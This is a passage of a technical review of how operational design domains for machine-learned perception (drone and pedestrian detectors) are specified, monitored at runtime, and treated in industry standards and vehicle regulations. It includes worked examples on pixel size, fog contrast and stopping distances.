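| drone of 0.5–1 m, up to 800 m away | object of 20–400 px², with 95% of objects at 20–100 px² |
| drone may enter or leave at the side of the view | positions evenly spread over the image |
| urban, suburban or rural surroundings | main patterns in the image repeat at intervals above 20 pixels |
| 6 am to 10 pm, sunny to slightly cloudy | average brightness within a set range |

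The third row is an image-level measure of how fine-grained the background is. A clear sky varies only over long distances in the image, while grass varies over short ones. Brightness here is the average of each pixel's largest colour value out of three, so a deep blue sky counts as brighter than it would with a greyscale average. Belcaid and colleagues don't publish the permitted range.

Writing down the limits revealed that 70% of the drones in the original dataset were in a narrow area at the centre of the image, although an intruder can appear anywhere. A detector trained on these images might have learned to detect drones only in the middle. To correct this, the group surrounded each image with background images and cut out a window at random, which moved the drone without changing its size in pixels. This and other alterations more than tripled the size of the dataset.

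Shrinking a whole camera image to the detector's input size would have made distant drones too small, so for the farthest zone the group cut the image into eight overlapping tiles at full resolution. For the nearer zones they used three larger tiles and shrank each from 1,080 to 640 pixels across. A size limit therefore has to state whether it applies before or after shrinking.

A more basic problem is that the published size limit is an area, 100 px², but Belcaid and colleagues seem to treat it as a side length. They conclude that the dataset complies because almost 95% of the boxes are smaller than 100 × 100 pixels, which is 10,000 px², a hundred times the stated limit. If the limits are areas, the largest permitted object is 10 × 10 pixels, only 4.5 times as wide as the smallest. A half-metre drone that just reached the minimum at 800 m would then exceed the maximum once it came closer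 than about 180 m, although the system has to be most accurate for close intruders. If the limits are side lengths, the same drone would stay within them down to 40 m.

The time and light limits don't fit together well either. It is dark at 10 pm in winter, and "sunny to slightly cloudy" presumably excludes darkness. This is a case for the dependent ranges that EASA recommends.

The limits came from experts' scenarios and the technical design. Belcaid and colleagues required the detector to miss fewer than 20% of drones but published no miss rates by size, brightness or background, so it is unknown whether the limits are in the right places. The paper's title also overstates its content, which describes a partial application of a draft standard, not a certificate from an authority. The specification was useful because it revealed the position bias, and the exact limits hardly mattered for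 that.

### People on a landing site

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested an ODD against a detector's errors in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). The test used a small unmanned aircraft in place of an air taxi. Before the aircraft lands, the detector searches images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing site.

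| Parameter | System-level ODD | Component-level ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | four overlapping zones on the airfield |
| Light and weather | daylight, good weather | – |

Torens and colleagues set the component-level limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. Each limit restricts something that affects the image. Altitude determines how many pixels a person covers, speed can cause motion blur, and the camera angle changes which side of a person is visible. The zones restrict the background to the plain surface of an airfield.

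The table also shows that the last 20 m of descent in any landing are inside the system's ODD but outside the detector's. Something other than the detector therefore has to make sure that nobody walks onto the site during that time.

The group made 12 flights in October 2022, 11 of them with mannequins on the ground. Some flights were deliberately outside the limits. The group then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 objects.

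| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the component-level ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Recall outside the ODD must have been well below 0.51, since the first row also includes images inside the ODD. If half of the mannequins were in images inside the ODD, recall for the other half was about 0.15.

This is the clearest evidence among these cases that limits on a learned component can separate reliable from unreliable conditions, but it doesn't show that the limits are in the right places. The planned altitudes were between 10 and 40 m, except for one flight at 80 m, so recall could have started to fall at 50 m or at 75 m. Speed and camera angle were also tested at only two values each: 5 and 15 m/s, and vertical and tilted by 45°.

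Torens and colleagues also pooled the results. Several flights differed from the standard one (40 m, 5 m/s, vertical camera) in only one respect, so separate recall figures would have shown which parameter mattered most. The training data included images from earlier flights with a similar purpose, so the images inside the ODD were also the most similar to it.

### What happens outside the limits

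The DLR's aircraft monitors its ODD during flight. One program compares altitude, speed, angle and position with the ODD's limits. It calculates altitude by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map from the height given by satellite navigation. A second program checks each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and share of edge pixels. The group chose these image properties after interviewing experts on perception.

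Separate limits for each property can overlook an unusual combination, so the second program also computes a joint measure, the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Here x contains the four values for the current image, μ contains their averages in the training images, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. If bright training images usually had many edges, a bright image with few edges has a high distance even when both values are within their own limits. A stricter cut-off makes the remaining detections more reliable but more often leaves the aircraft without any detections.

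On the last flight, the group stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so a simple threshold would have separated the two perfectly. However, the test covered only one severe blur over one airfield, and a sharp image of an empty stretch of road can also have few edges. Torens and colleagues don't report the detector's recall with the tape, so the test shows that the program can recognise blur, but not how much blur the detector tolerates.

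A safety switch marks a detection as trustworthy only if both programs find everything within limits. Otherwise a warning light comes on, a counter shows how many images the programs have recently rejected, and the pilot, who can still see the camera image, decides what to do. This was a demonstration, and the monitors were not connected to the autopilot.

The labelling effort was modest, at 587 images. Covering the domain in EASA's sense would take far more. With five bands for each of the seven numerical parameters (altitude, speed, angle and the four image properties), there are

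5⁷ = 78,125 boxes

The flights produced 6,993 images. Even if every image had fallen into a different box, more than 90% of the boxes would have been empty, although many boxes represent combinations that can't occur.

### Applying the method to a road vehicle

Kaakai and colleagues give mostly institutional reasons for not adopting road guidance in aviation: aviation has different regulators, stricter assurance and its own existing standards. None of these reasons prevents a car maker from borrowing the two-level ODD. Kaakai and colleagues regard one road proposal, the "µODD" of Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), as close to their own. It divides an ODD into parts, each with its own limits on safety-relevant parameters, and can link each part to validation tests.

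The landing site is still a much easier case than a street. A person's size in the image changes by a factor of 2.5 between 20 and 50 m. For a pedestrian between 5 and 50 m from a car, it changes by a factor of 10, and the pedestrian may be partly hidden. The air taxi can also hover, take another image or land elsewhere, and a trained pilot is watching. The drone detector must handle a wider range of sizes and backgrounds, but it only has to recognise one kind of intruder and doesn't steer anything.

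The biggest advantage is that the aircraft can estimate how large a person on the ground would appear, whether or not the detector has found anyone, because the camera points down from a known height. A car can't make this estimate for a pedestrian it has missed.

A developer can avoid this problem for size, because a car needs to detect people only within its stopping distance. Suppose tests show that a detector is reliable for children at least 34 pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a child of 1.1 m appears that tall at 40 m. By the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues used, a car at 48 km/h needs 26 m to stop on dry asphalt but 51 m on wet asphalt. To stop within 40 m on the wet road, it has to drive no faster than about 42 km/h. The developer can therefore convert the pixel limit into a wet-road speed limit in the system-level ODD, which the car can obey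 without having detected anybody.

Occlusion cannot be converted this way. Driving more slowly past parked cars gives the detector more time after a child comes into view, but no speed guarantees that half of the child will be visible.

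## What industry standards have taken up

EASA's guidance for aviation lists brightness, contrast and blur as parameters that a developer may have to specify. Most standards for road vehicles allow for such properties but do not list them. The main exception is a guideline from the Japanese car industry, which covers them in detail but is not binding.

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An annex labelled "informative" contains no requirements. Even the requirements are voluntary for developers unless a law or contract refers to the standard.

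### Room for additions in ISO 34503

In the ISO 34503 ODD tree, the clauses on illumination and particulates come closest to describing image properties. They cover the light and air around the vehicle, but an image's brightness also depends on the camera's exposure. The table of contents has no heading for the image, or for another road user's distance, apparent size or occlusion. The standard covers the drivable area in about five pages, and road users and the subject vehicle together in about two.

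Under ISO's 2022 draft, anyone describing an operating environment may add attributes, with their own units, if the listed ones don't adequately represent it. They must justify each addition, put it in the right group and specify an objective way to measure it. The published edition also has clauses on extensibility and objective boundaries. A shuttle maker could therefore add an occlusion ratio below the entry for pedestrians and still follow the standard.

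Another rule in the draft complicates this, because it requires drafters to define ODD attributes so that the vehicle can know their values in near real time and compare current conditions with the ODD. Image brightness meets the rule, but the occlusion ratio of an undetected pedestrian doesn't. The scope statement excludes monitoring requirements, so it is unclear how strictly the rule applies. Read literally, the rule supports using object-level descriptors only in performance requirements.

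Image-level descriptors are hard to place because the taxonomy has no branch for the sensor. An informative annex extends the ODD to "vehicle internal aspects", which is probably the best place for a limit on blur or a dirty lens.

No revision seems to be under way. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the first edition, from August 2023, as current and showed no successor.

### The Japanese list of perception disturbances

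The most detailed treatment is the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026). The association published the first version in October 2020 and added models of perception disturbances in December 2021. The current version, 4.0, dated 1 March 2026, adds scenarios with pedestrians.

The association's reasoning is similar to the argument for finer descriptors. The word "rain" is enough for a person, but an automated system has to deal with the physical effects of rain, such as a weaker sensor signal or less grip. The framework therefore classifies conditions by whether they disturb perception, decisions or control of the vehicle. A perception disturbance is anything that keeps a sensor from correctly perceiving its surroundings.

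The association sorts the causes of these disturbances by where they arise and then divides them further until it reaches properties such as colour, shape, material and movement.

| Where the cause arises | Groups | Examples for a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensor | vehicle posture, the sensor, the surface in front of it | tight turns, reflections inside the lens, mud on the windscreen |
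| Surroundings | road surface, roadside and overhead structures, the space between, other moving objects | shadows of guardrails, fog, low sun, a parked vehicle hiding the target |
| Target | lanes, signs and signals, obstacles, road users | clothing colour, body size, posture, distance |

These causes form the rows of a large matrix for each type of sensor. The columns are the ways that sensor can fail. For a camera, they follow the stages of processing, from the optics and image sensor to feature extraction, classification, position estimation and tracking. They include motion blur, underexposure, low contrast, hidden objects and objects missing from the training data. Where a cause can lead to a failure, the matrix rates the effect as small, medium or large. Dense fog, for example, has a small effect on radar but a large one on lidar and cameras.

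The expert checklist by Zendel and colleagues also followed light from its source to the algorithm. The Japanese matrix adds the ratings, which for a pedestrian in a camera image include:

| Property of the pedestrian | Rated effect |
|---|---|
| Colour and pattern of hair and clothes | large |
| Colour similar to the background | large |
| Shape, including posture, clothes and baggage | large |
| Size, including adult or child | large |
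| Walking speed and movement of arms and legs | medium |
| Very short distance | medium |
| Very long distance | small |
| Reflectors | small |

Most of these ratings agree with the evidence from datasets and experiments, particularly for size and for contrast with the background. The large rating for tight turns also fits the earlier estimates of motion blur.

The small rating for long distance is harder to accept, because distance was among the strongest predictors of missed pedestrians for the camera detectors tested on nuScenes. The rating for reflectors is also hard to accept, because two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's track tests didn't brake at all for a dummy with reflective strips. The ratings appear to be expert judgements about each physical effect in isolation. A small reflector changes few pixels, but a detector may still fail to recognise the person wearing it.

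### Choosing tests from the matrix

The matrix can also reduce the number of combinations to test. Each column lists the causes of one physical effect. The association regards these causes as interchangeable, so a tester can choose one or a few to represent the column. The chosen cause has to cover conditions at least as severe as any in the ODD, and the tester should be able to reproduce it reliably. If fog, spray and falling snow all lower contrast, testing one of them may be enough.

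A tester likewise examines two causes together only if their physical effects could amplify each other, and skips pairs whose effects are independent or weaken each other. This is more selective than covering all pairs, and it requires a reason for every pair skipped.

The weak point is the assumption that physically equivalent causes affect a learned detector in the same way. A detector trained on many foggy images may work in fog but fail in spray that lowers contrast by the same amount. Shen and colleagues found something similar when they compared different kinds of noise. The column for objects missing from the training data allows for this type of failure, but a tester who chooses test conditions by physics alone won't discover which cause the detector has not learned to handle.

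The association uses classical computer-vision methods to illustrate how a camera system recognises objects, because it considers no single method definitive. The framework is therefore more useful for understanding what reaches the camera than how a modern detector processes it.

### From visibility in metres to contrast in the image

An annex works through three camera disturbances in detail: occlusion, loss of contrast and fine detail in fog, rain or snow, and overexposure. The calculation for fog shows how a weather condition turns into an object-level descriptor. It starts with the brightness of an object seen through fog:

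L = L₀ · e^(−σd) + L_f · (1 − e^(−σd))

Here L₀ is the object's brightness without fog, L_f the brightness of the fog, d the distance and σ a coefficient that rises with fog density. The first term is the light from the object that reaches the camera. The second is light that the fog scatters into the camera from elsewhere. As the distance increases, the first term shrinks and every object takes on the brightness of the fog.

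For a black object seen against the fog, contrast therefore falls as

C = e^(−σd)

and any other object seen against the fog keeps the same fraction of its original contrast. Visibility V is the distance at which only 5% remains, which gives

V = ln(1/0.05) / σ ≈ 3.0 / σ

Some sources use 2% instead, which raises the constant from 3.0 to 3.9. A visibility figure in an ODD should therefore state its threshold.

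With a visibility of 100 m, σ is 0.03 per metre, and a child 40 m away appears with 30% of the original contrast. The table also includes the distances a car at 48 km/h needs to stop on dry and wet asphalt, calculated with the formula Vassilev and colleagues used.

| Visibility (5% threshold) | Contrast left at 26 m (dry stop) | At 40 m | At 51 m (wet stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 86% | 79% | 74% |
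| 100 m | 46% | 30% | 22% |
| 50 m | 21% | 9% | 5% |

At 40 m, the last row matches the densest fog that Li and colleagues added to their images.

On a street, the child usually stands in front of something other than fog, and the loss of contrast can then be greater. Suppose the child's coat has a brightness of 40 candela per square metre, a wall just behind it 200 and the fog 300. In clear air, the contrast relative to the wall is 0.80. From 40 m away in fog with a visibility of 100 m, the coat appears at about 222 and the wall at 270, so the contrast is only 0.18. That is 22% of the original value, instead of the 30% that remains against fog alone, because the fog also brightens the wall.

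Solving the first formula for visibility gives a limit that can be set in the ODD. Suppose tests show that a detector needs at least 30% of the contrast that an object has in clear air. This figure is invented, because the association gives no minimum contrast for a detector. To detect an object seen against the fog as far away as its stopping distance at 48 km/h, the car then needs a visibility of about 65 m on a dry road and 127 m on a wet one. A weather station can measure visibility, so checking the limit doesn't require the vehicle to detect anybody first.

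The formulas cover contrast but not the loss of fine detail, for which the association found no governing equation. It uses the brightness of the light source, visibility and distance as parameters for both. It also distinguishes fog that fills the whole view from a patch around the target or along the lane, and records how quickly the disturbance changes and how long it lasts. An image-level descriptor would suit uniform fog, while a patch around one car would need an object-level one.

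To make the tests severe, the association matches targets to the colour of their background, using black or grey for asphalt and concrete, and white for snow. But an object exactly as bright as the road behind it has no contrast, so by the formula fog makes no difference to it. Shadows, lights and edges still give real cars some contrast. To separate the effect of the fog from that of the colour, a tester would also need to run the test in clear air.

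### Occlusion, overexposure and what the framework leaves out

For occlusion, the association considers how much of the target is hidden, for how long, and which part. It chooses test cases in which the features most important for recognition are hidden. This is better than using a single occlusion ratio, and it fits the finding in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that miss rates depend on which part of a pedestrian is hidden.

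The framework uses geometry to treat the traffic situations that cause occlusion separately. It defines 24 positions around the automated vehicle and identifies which ones another vehicle can hide. A large vehicle directly ahead hides one position on a straight road. The number rises to nine when left and right bends are included. The association reduces this to five by dropping positions that a more dangerous case already covers. For instance, a hidden car two places away would have to move into a nearer hidden position before it mattered. Similar lists cover road structures and the crests of hills.

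The model of overexposure makes the dependence on the camera explicit:

pixel value = brightness in the scene × exposure time × gain × fixed properties of the camera

The camera sets the exposure from the average brightness of part of the previous image. If the light changes abruptly, as at the end of a tunnel, the setting is briefly wrong and bright areas lose all detail.

The values the framework sets are ranges of conditions to test. For example, the lidar tests for reflections from raindrops use data from a rain facility set to 50 mm/h, the top of the "heavy" band in PAS 1883. The scenario descriptions specify what the tester should vary, but not the recall a detector must reach.

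The camera scenarios also come from automated lane keeping, in which other vehicles cut in, pull out or brake. No camera scenario has a pedestrian crossing the road, although one of the lidar scenarios in rain does. A shuttle maker who wants to test for a half-hidden child can take the causes and the physics from the framework but has to create the scenario.

Many of these tests would take place in a simulator, whose fog may not resemble real fog. A reference annex recommends comparing simulated and real sensor data first without any disturbance and then with it. If the two already differ in clear air, at least part of the mismatch comes from something other than the fog model. The association cautions that the numbers in this annex are not definitive.

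### Perception scenarios in ISO 34502

ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a framework for evaluating safety with test scenarios, uses a similar division into perception, traffic and vehicle control. Perception scenarios fill Annex C, which at 21 pages is the longest of the standard's twelve annexes, all of them informative (non-binding). The free sample of the standard stops before Annex C, but the annex probably resembles the Japanese taxonomy, because the Japanese framework is two years older and one of its stated aims is to support international standards.

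The annex is of limited use for the case of a child on a residential street. The main text restricts the standard to limited-access highways, where pedestrians are rare. It also restricts the analysis to general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and excludes a learned algorithm's limitations in classifying what the sensor detects. A separate analysis of the system is needed to find out whether a detector misses children because its training data included too few.

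ISO keeps its analysis independent of the implementation so that several manufacturers, as well as regulators, can use it. But ISO concedes that the exact values that make a scenario most dangerous depend on the system, for example on the number and position of its sensors. That is a good reason for a general standard not to set a minimum pixel height or a maximum occlusion ratio.

The examples of safety targets also leave details open. In one, the perception software must pass on incorrectly perceived objects less than once in *y* hours, and the developer has to supply *y*.

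### Visibility tags in ISO 34504

ISO 34504 is a scheme for labelling test scenarios so that organisations can sort and exchange them. The final draft (ISO, 2023) requires the tags for a road user to address nine topics, including "visibility" and "enhancing conspicuity". "Enhancing conspicuity" presumably covers features that make a person easier to notice, such as lights or reflective clothing. These two topics are the closest any requirement in the ISO 34500 series comes to naming object-level descriptors.

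Other tags distinguish children, adults, people in wheelchairs and people pushing strollers. Animal tags use the animal's real size, not its size in the image. Small animals are less than 0.5 m in both height and width, and large ones are more than 1 m in either.

Most tags are qualitative, and users may define them differently. ISO illustrates this with the tag "in front of", applied to six cars around a bus. One car is clearly in front and one clearly isn't, but whether the tag fits the other four depends on which parts of the vehicles a person compares. Two testers could similarly disagree about whether a pedestrian is "partly hidden" unless they agree on an occlusion ratio. Users may add more specific tags, so they could define one for each range of occlusion ratios.

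A scenario category with no visibility tag includes road users of any visibility, so a tester could fill the category "child crossing at dusk" entirely with children in plain view. Visibility tags make hidden pedestrians easier to find in a database, but they don't require anyone to include hidden pedestrians in tests.

### Standards that leave the choice to the developer

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example because a detector performs poorly in a certain situation. The standard calls a condition in a scenario that leads to such a hazard a "triggering condition". Low sun can be one, and so can a parked car that hides half of a child. Developers have to identify the triggering conditions for their own system and evaluate the risk, so a maker who knows that its detector misses half-hidden people has to take this into account. But the standard leaves it to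 the maker to discover this weakness and to decide how much occlusion is too much. Anyone who applies ISO 34502 has to apply ISO 21448 as well.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data for training and testing. Developers have to set requirements for their datasets, such as completeness and representativeness. They could check these by dividing each property into bands and counting the data in each band, as EASA suggests for aviation, but they would still have to choose the properties and bands themselves.

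UL 4600, a standard from the US safety organisation UL, covers the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Koopman was its main author. Like the earlier list by Koopman and Fratrik, it gives developers many topics to consider, but it sets no pass-or-fail values for performance. A safety case that ignored occlusion would be easy to criticise, yet a developer could meet the standard with any limit that the argument supports.

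OpenODD is a format for writing down the limits of an ODD. ASAM released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025, free of charge. The data model covers lists of attributes and rules that include or exclude conditions, and users can convert an ODD between formats such as YAML (a structured text format) and spreadsheets. ASAM describes the format as extensible and says that its attributes must be measurable and verifiable, so a user should be able to add average image brightness with a permitted range.

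Two manufacturers using the same format could still use different formulas for contrast, so the same value could mean different things. The finished IEEE standard from the P2020 group helps only with measurements of the camera itself, not of a pedestrian in a street.

In a concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM wrote that an ODD definition must be valid throughout the vehicle's lifetime. But a limit on fog or pixel height may become too strict or too loose when a software update replaces the detector. This is a reason to keep such limits in a separate specification for the component, which the maker can revise with each update, and to check after every revision that the ODD for the whole vehicle is still valid.

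| Document | Image or object properties | Values | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 34503 | no headings for them; users may add attributes | set by the drafter | voluntary standard |
| ISO 34502 | perception scenarios in Annex C | safety targets set by the developer | voluntary standard; annex informative |
| ISO 34504, final draft | visibility, conspicuity, adult or child | mostly qualitative; animal sizes in metres | tags must address visibility, but a category may omit it |
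| ISO 21448 | any that act as triggering conditions | set by the developer | voluntary standard; requires developers to identify them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | any needed to specify the data | set by the developer | voluntary specification |
| Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association | colour, contrast, blur, size, posture, distance, occlusion | ranges of test conditions; no required recall | industry guideline |
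| ASAM OpenODD | any that the user adds | set by the user | voluntary format |
| UL 4600 | any that the safety case needs | set by the developer | voluntary standard |
| IEEE standard from P2020 | contrast and other measures of camera quality | methods of measurement | voluntary standard |

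## What vehicle regulators have taken up

A regulator can require manufacturers to include image or object properties in the operating conditions they declare, or it can build such properties into a prescribed test by specifying the dummy, light level and obstruction. As of late 2026, declared conditions are still almost entirely scene-level. The clearest exception is a European rule on automated parking, which requires the manufacturer to specify the smallest road user its system can detect. Prescribed tests cover more of these properties, mainly for emergency braking.

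### A UN regulation awaiting adoption

In June 2026 a United Nations forum backed the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, set out in two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is also meant for countries such as the United States and Canada, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

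Regulation 185 is still a draft, although UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force about a month after its report. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the contracting parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. The law firm Bennett Jones explains in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the GTR binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law.

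Under the new rules, an automated system has to drive at least as well as a competent human within a defined ODD. Manufacturers show this mainly through a safety case, audits of their safety management, and monitoring after sale. The co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely on these more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

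Manufacturers must define an ODD, but the rules don't seem to include a common list of attributes for it. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a working paper that lists "ODD description taxonomy" among the items the first versions did not address. The official notices and session reports don't mention brightness, blur, apparent size or occlusion as something to declare, though this is weaker evidence than a complete list of required attributes that omitted them would be.

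An older rule, UN Regulation 157, covers automated lane keeping. *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022), from the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate (DGITM), quotes the regulation's definition of an ODD, which lists environment, geography, time of day, traffic, infrastructure, speed range, weather and "other conditions". A manufacturer could include image brightness under "other conditions", but the definition doesn't require it.

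### What the European Union asks for

The European Union has had binding rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles on predefined routes or areas and automated valet parking. The manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD, and the vehicle has to recognise when it is about to leave them. The conditions it must recognise include:

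- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity, including when lights are in use
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- road category
- geographical area, where applicable

All of these are scene-level descriptors. Light intensity is the closest to an image property, but it describes the light around the vehicle. The word "include" allows other descriptors to be added.

Image-level descriptors might fit better in another part of the file, where the manufacturer has to list "all input and sensed variables", with the working range of each and its effect on the system's behaviour. Average image brightness could be such a variable. But the regulation doesn't specify whether the term covers properties of the raw image or only what the software derives from it, such as the distance to a pedestrian, so two manufacturers could submit very different lists.

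Object properties appear in the performance requirements instead. In town and on rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is obstructed, the vehicle only has to reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A shuttle travelling at 50 km/h may therefore hit an obstructed child at 30 km/h and still meet this requirement.

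The regulation doesn't define "obstructed". A child whose lower half stays hidden behind a parked car could belong in either class, and the manufacturer's duty depends on the class. An occlusion ratio would decide which class applies, although the regulation would also need to specify when to measure it.

A neighbouring clause comes closer to a measurable limit. It covers road users who cut into the vehicle's lane, including pedestrians who may start to cross. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is above

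TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the relative speed, β the maximum deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force. For a vehicle with seated and belted passengers, the values are 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s. At 40 km/h the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or about 13 m.

This duty applies only if the road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the cut-in. This is an object-level condition, expressed as a time instead of the share of the road user that is hidden. A child walking at 5 km/h covers one metre in 0.72 seconds, so the child has to be visible for roughly the last metre. The regulation doesn't specify how much of the child must be visible, and it doesn't connect this clause to the one on obstructed pedestrians.

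Under the regulation, missed detections are also a hazard in their own right. Its definition of operational safety covers false and missed detections, along with disturbances such as fog, shadows and sunlight. The approval authority must check critical scenarios, such as an "object difficult to detect". A manufacturer must therefore address any such weakness it knows of, as under ISO 21448, even though occlusion is not among the conditions it declares.

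### The smallest road user in a car park

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. Vehicles with automated valet parking can now be approved for unlimited production if the manufacturer of the parking system meets extra requirements. Fully automated vehicles for other uses are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year.

One of them is to specify the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer also specifies a safety distance and a maximum speed, which may not exceed 30 km/h. Testers then place the smallest relevant object around the parked vehicle, and the vehicle must not start. They also place it in the vehicle's path, for example behind a curve, in a parking space, and at the top and bottom of ramps.

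This is a declared object-level property in a binding rule. It refers to the object's real size, which is related to its height in pixels. If a manufacturer declares an object 0.8 m tall and a speed of 30 km/h, the car needs about 13 m to stop on dry asphalt, by the formula that Vassilev and colleagues used. At that distance, with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, the object is about 76 pixels tall, and the detector has to work at that size.

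The Commission sets no minimum for the declared size, so a manufacturer could in principle declare a large one. The declaration determines what the authority tests, but a separate clause requires the system to avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path. Declaring 0.8 m would therefore not excuse hitting a crawling baby.

Occlusion gets less detail. The tests include moving objects that are obstructed and unobstructed, again without a definition of either.

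### France's list of descriptors

The French ministry's document is the most useful regulatory text on this question because it contains arguments about what belongs in an ODD. The list is advisory, and DGITM expected it to change. It draws on reviews by two French projects, PRISSMA and SAM, from which DGITM concludes that all approaches describe the fixed road environment, but only some include visibility, traffic density or "static masks" (fixed things that block the view).

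DGITM's own list covers road layout, visibility, signs, grip and traffic conditions. Visibility includes day and night, fog, rain, snow and low-angle light, as well as minimum angles or fields of view. DGITM deliberately leaves out "targets", such as pedestrians and other vehicles, and assigns them to driving scenarios. An appendix shows how a manufacturer could include them, using the size of detectable objects as an example: over 100 cm for a vehicle without remote supervision, which would exclude most two-year-olds, and over 10 cm for a vehicle with it.

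The minimum field of view is a substitute for an occlusion ratio. DGITM notes that it is very close to a measure of system performance, without revealing which objects the system can detect. It is also a property of the street, so an operator can measure it before carrying passengers.

The gap between parked cars and the shuttle's path can lead to a speed limit. If the gap is one metre, a child walking out at 5 km/h comes into view 0.72 seconds before reaching the path. By the European braking formula, a vehicle at 20 km/h needs 0.71 seconds' warning to avoid a collision, so the limit would be about 20 km/h. A vehicle at 40 km/h needs 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 1.6 m. The calculation doesn't require the vehicle to see anyone behind the parked cars, but it assumes that the detector finds the child as soon as the child emerges, which a developer would have to show separately.

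### The United States, Britain, China and Japan

US federal policy has relied on guidance. In a 2017 passage that DGITM quotes, the road-safety agency NHTSA encouraged companies to document an ODD that covers road types, speeds, day or night and weather limits. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in January, NHTSA asked the public about the draft GTR, including possible conflicts with US safety standards. Countries in the underlying agreement are expected to start adopting all or part of a GTR or explain why they can't. US states can set their own conditions. California, for example, has asked manufacturers in its permit rules to name their ODD and difficult conditions such as snow, fog and wet roads.

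Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows self-driving features to be authorised for particular locations and circumstances. It leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations, which the government planned for 2027.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers level 3 and level 4 systems and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told the UN group that the standard builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. Those could include perception limits, but none appear in the published summary.

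Japan's transport ministry sets operating conditions for each system it approves. When it approved Honda's traffic-jam system in 2020, the conditions excluded heavy rain, snow, dense fog and strong backlight that kept the system from recognising nearby vehicles or the lane. This limit depends on what the sensors can perceive, but it has no numerical threshold, and an outsider can't check it without knowing what the system recognised.

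In the table, "not required" means that the relevant legal or policy text leaves such properties out. "None found" means only that official notices and summaries don't mention them.

| Jurisdiction | Image or object property in the declared domain | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | none found; no common ODD taxonomy | regulation awaiting adoption; GTR needs national law |
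| EU, driverless vehicles | not required; manufacturer may add them | in force |
| EU, automated valet parking | required: smallest detectable road user | in force since March 2026 |
| France, ministry list | not required; object size is an optional example | advisory |
| United States, federal | not required by the 2017 guidance; no binding text found | voluntary |
| United Kingdom | none found | detailed regulations pending |
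| China | none found | published; applies from July 2027 |
| Japan | none found with a numerical limit | conditions set for each system |

### Tests that fix the dummy and the light

A prescribed test can specify the object and the lighting precisely without referring to an ODD. The main legal example is FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024 for all new light vehicles. It applies to ordinary cars with a human driver, and its pedestrian tests specify several properties that ODD declarations leave out.

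Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme that rates new cars, uses similar tests. Its ratings aren't law, but the European Commission allows authorities to use its scenarios as guidance for situations with crossing pedestrians and cyclists. The values in the table come from the 2023 edition of the protocols. They illustrate the approach but may be out of date, because Euro NCAP revised the protocols for 2026.

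| Property | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP, 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | at least 2,000 lux | above 2,000 lux |
| Darkness | at most 0.2 lux, with low and high beams | with and without street lighting |
| Dummies | adult about 1.8 m, child about 1.15 m | same sizes |
| Clothing | black top, blue trousers | dark top, blue trousers |
| Hidden pedestrian | child emerging from behind parked cars, in daylight | child emerging from behind parked cars |
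| Car's speed in that test | 10–50 km/h | 10–60 km/h |

These numbers are easy to enforce. A tester can measure lux with a meter and buy the same dummy other testers use, and under FMVSS 127 the car passes only if it doesn't touch the dummy. The tester doesn't need to know whether the car uses a camera, radar or both.

But a car can pass at the tested values and fail between them. FMVSS 127 has no pedestrian test between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a gap that includes dusk and nearly all street lighting. In Kidd and Spivey's track tests, one car's braking changed greatly within that gap, and two cars failed when the pedestrian dummy wore reflective strips, which the standard outfit doesn't have.

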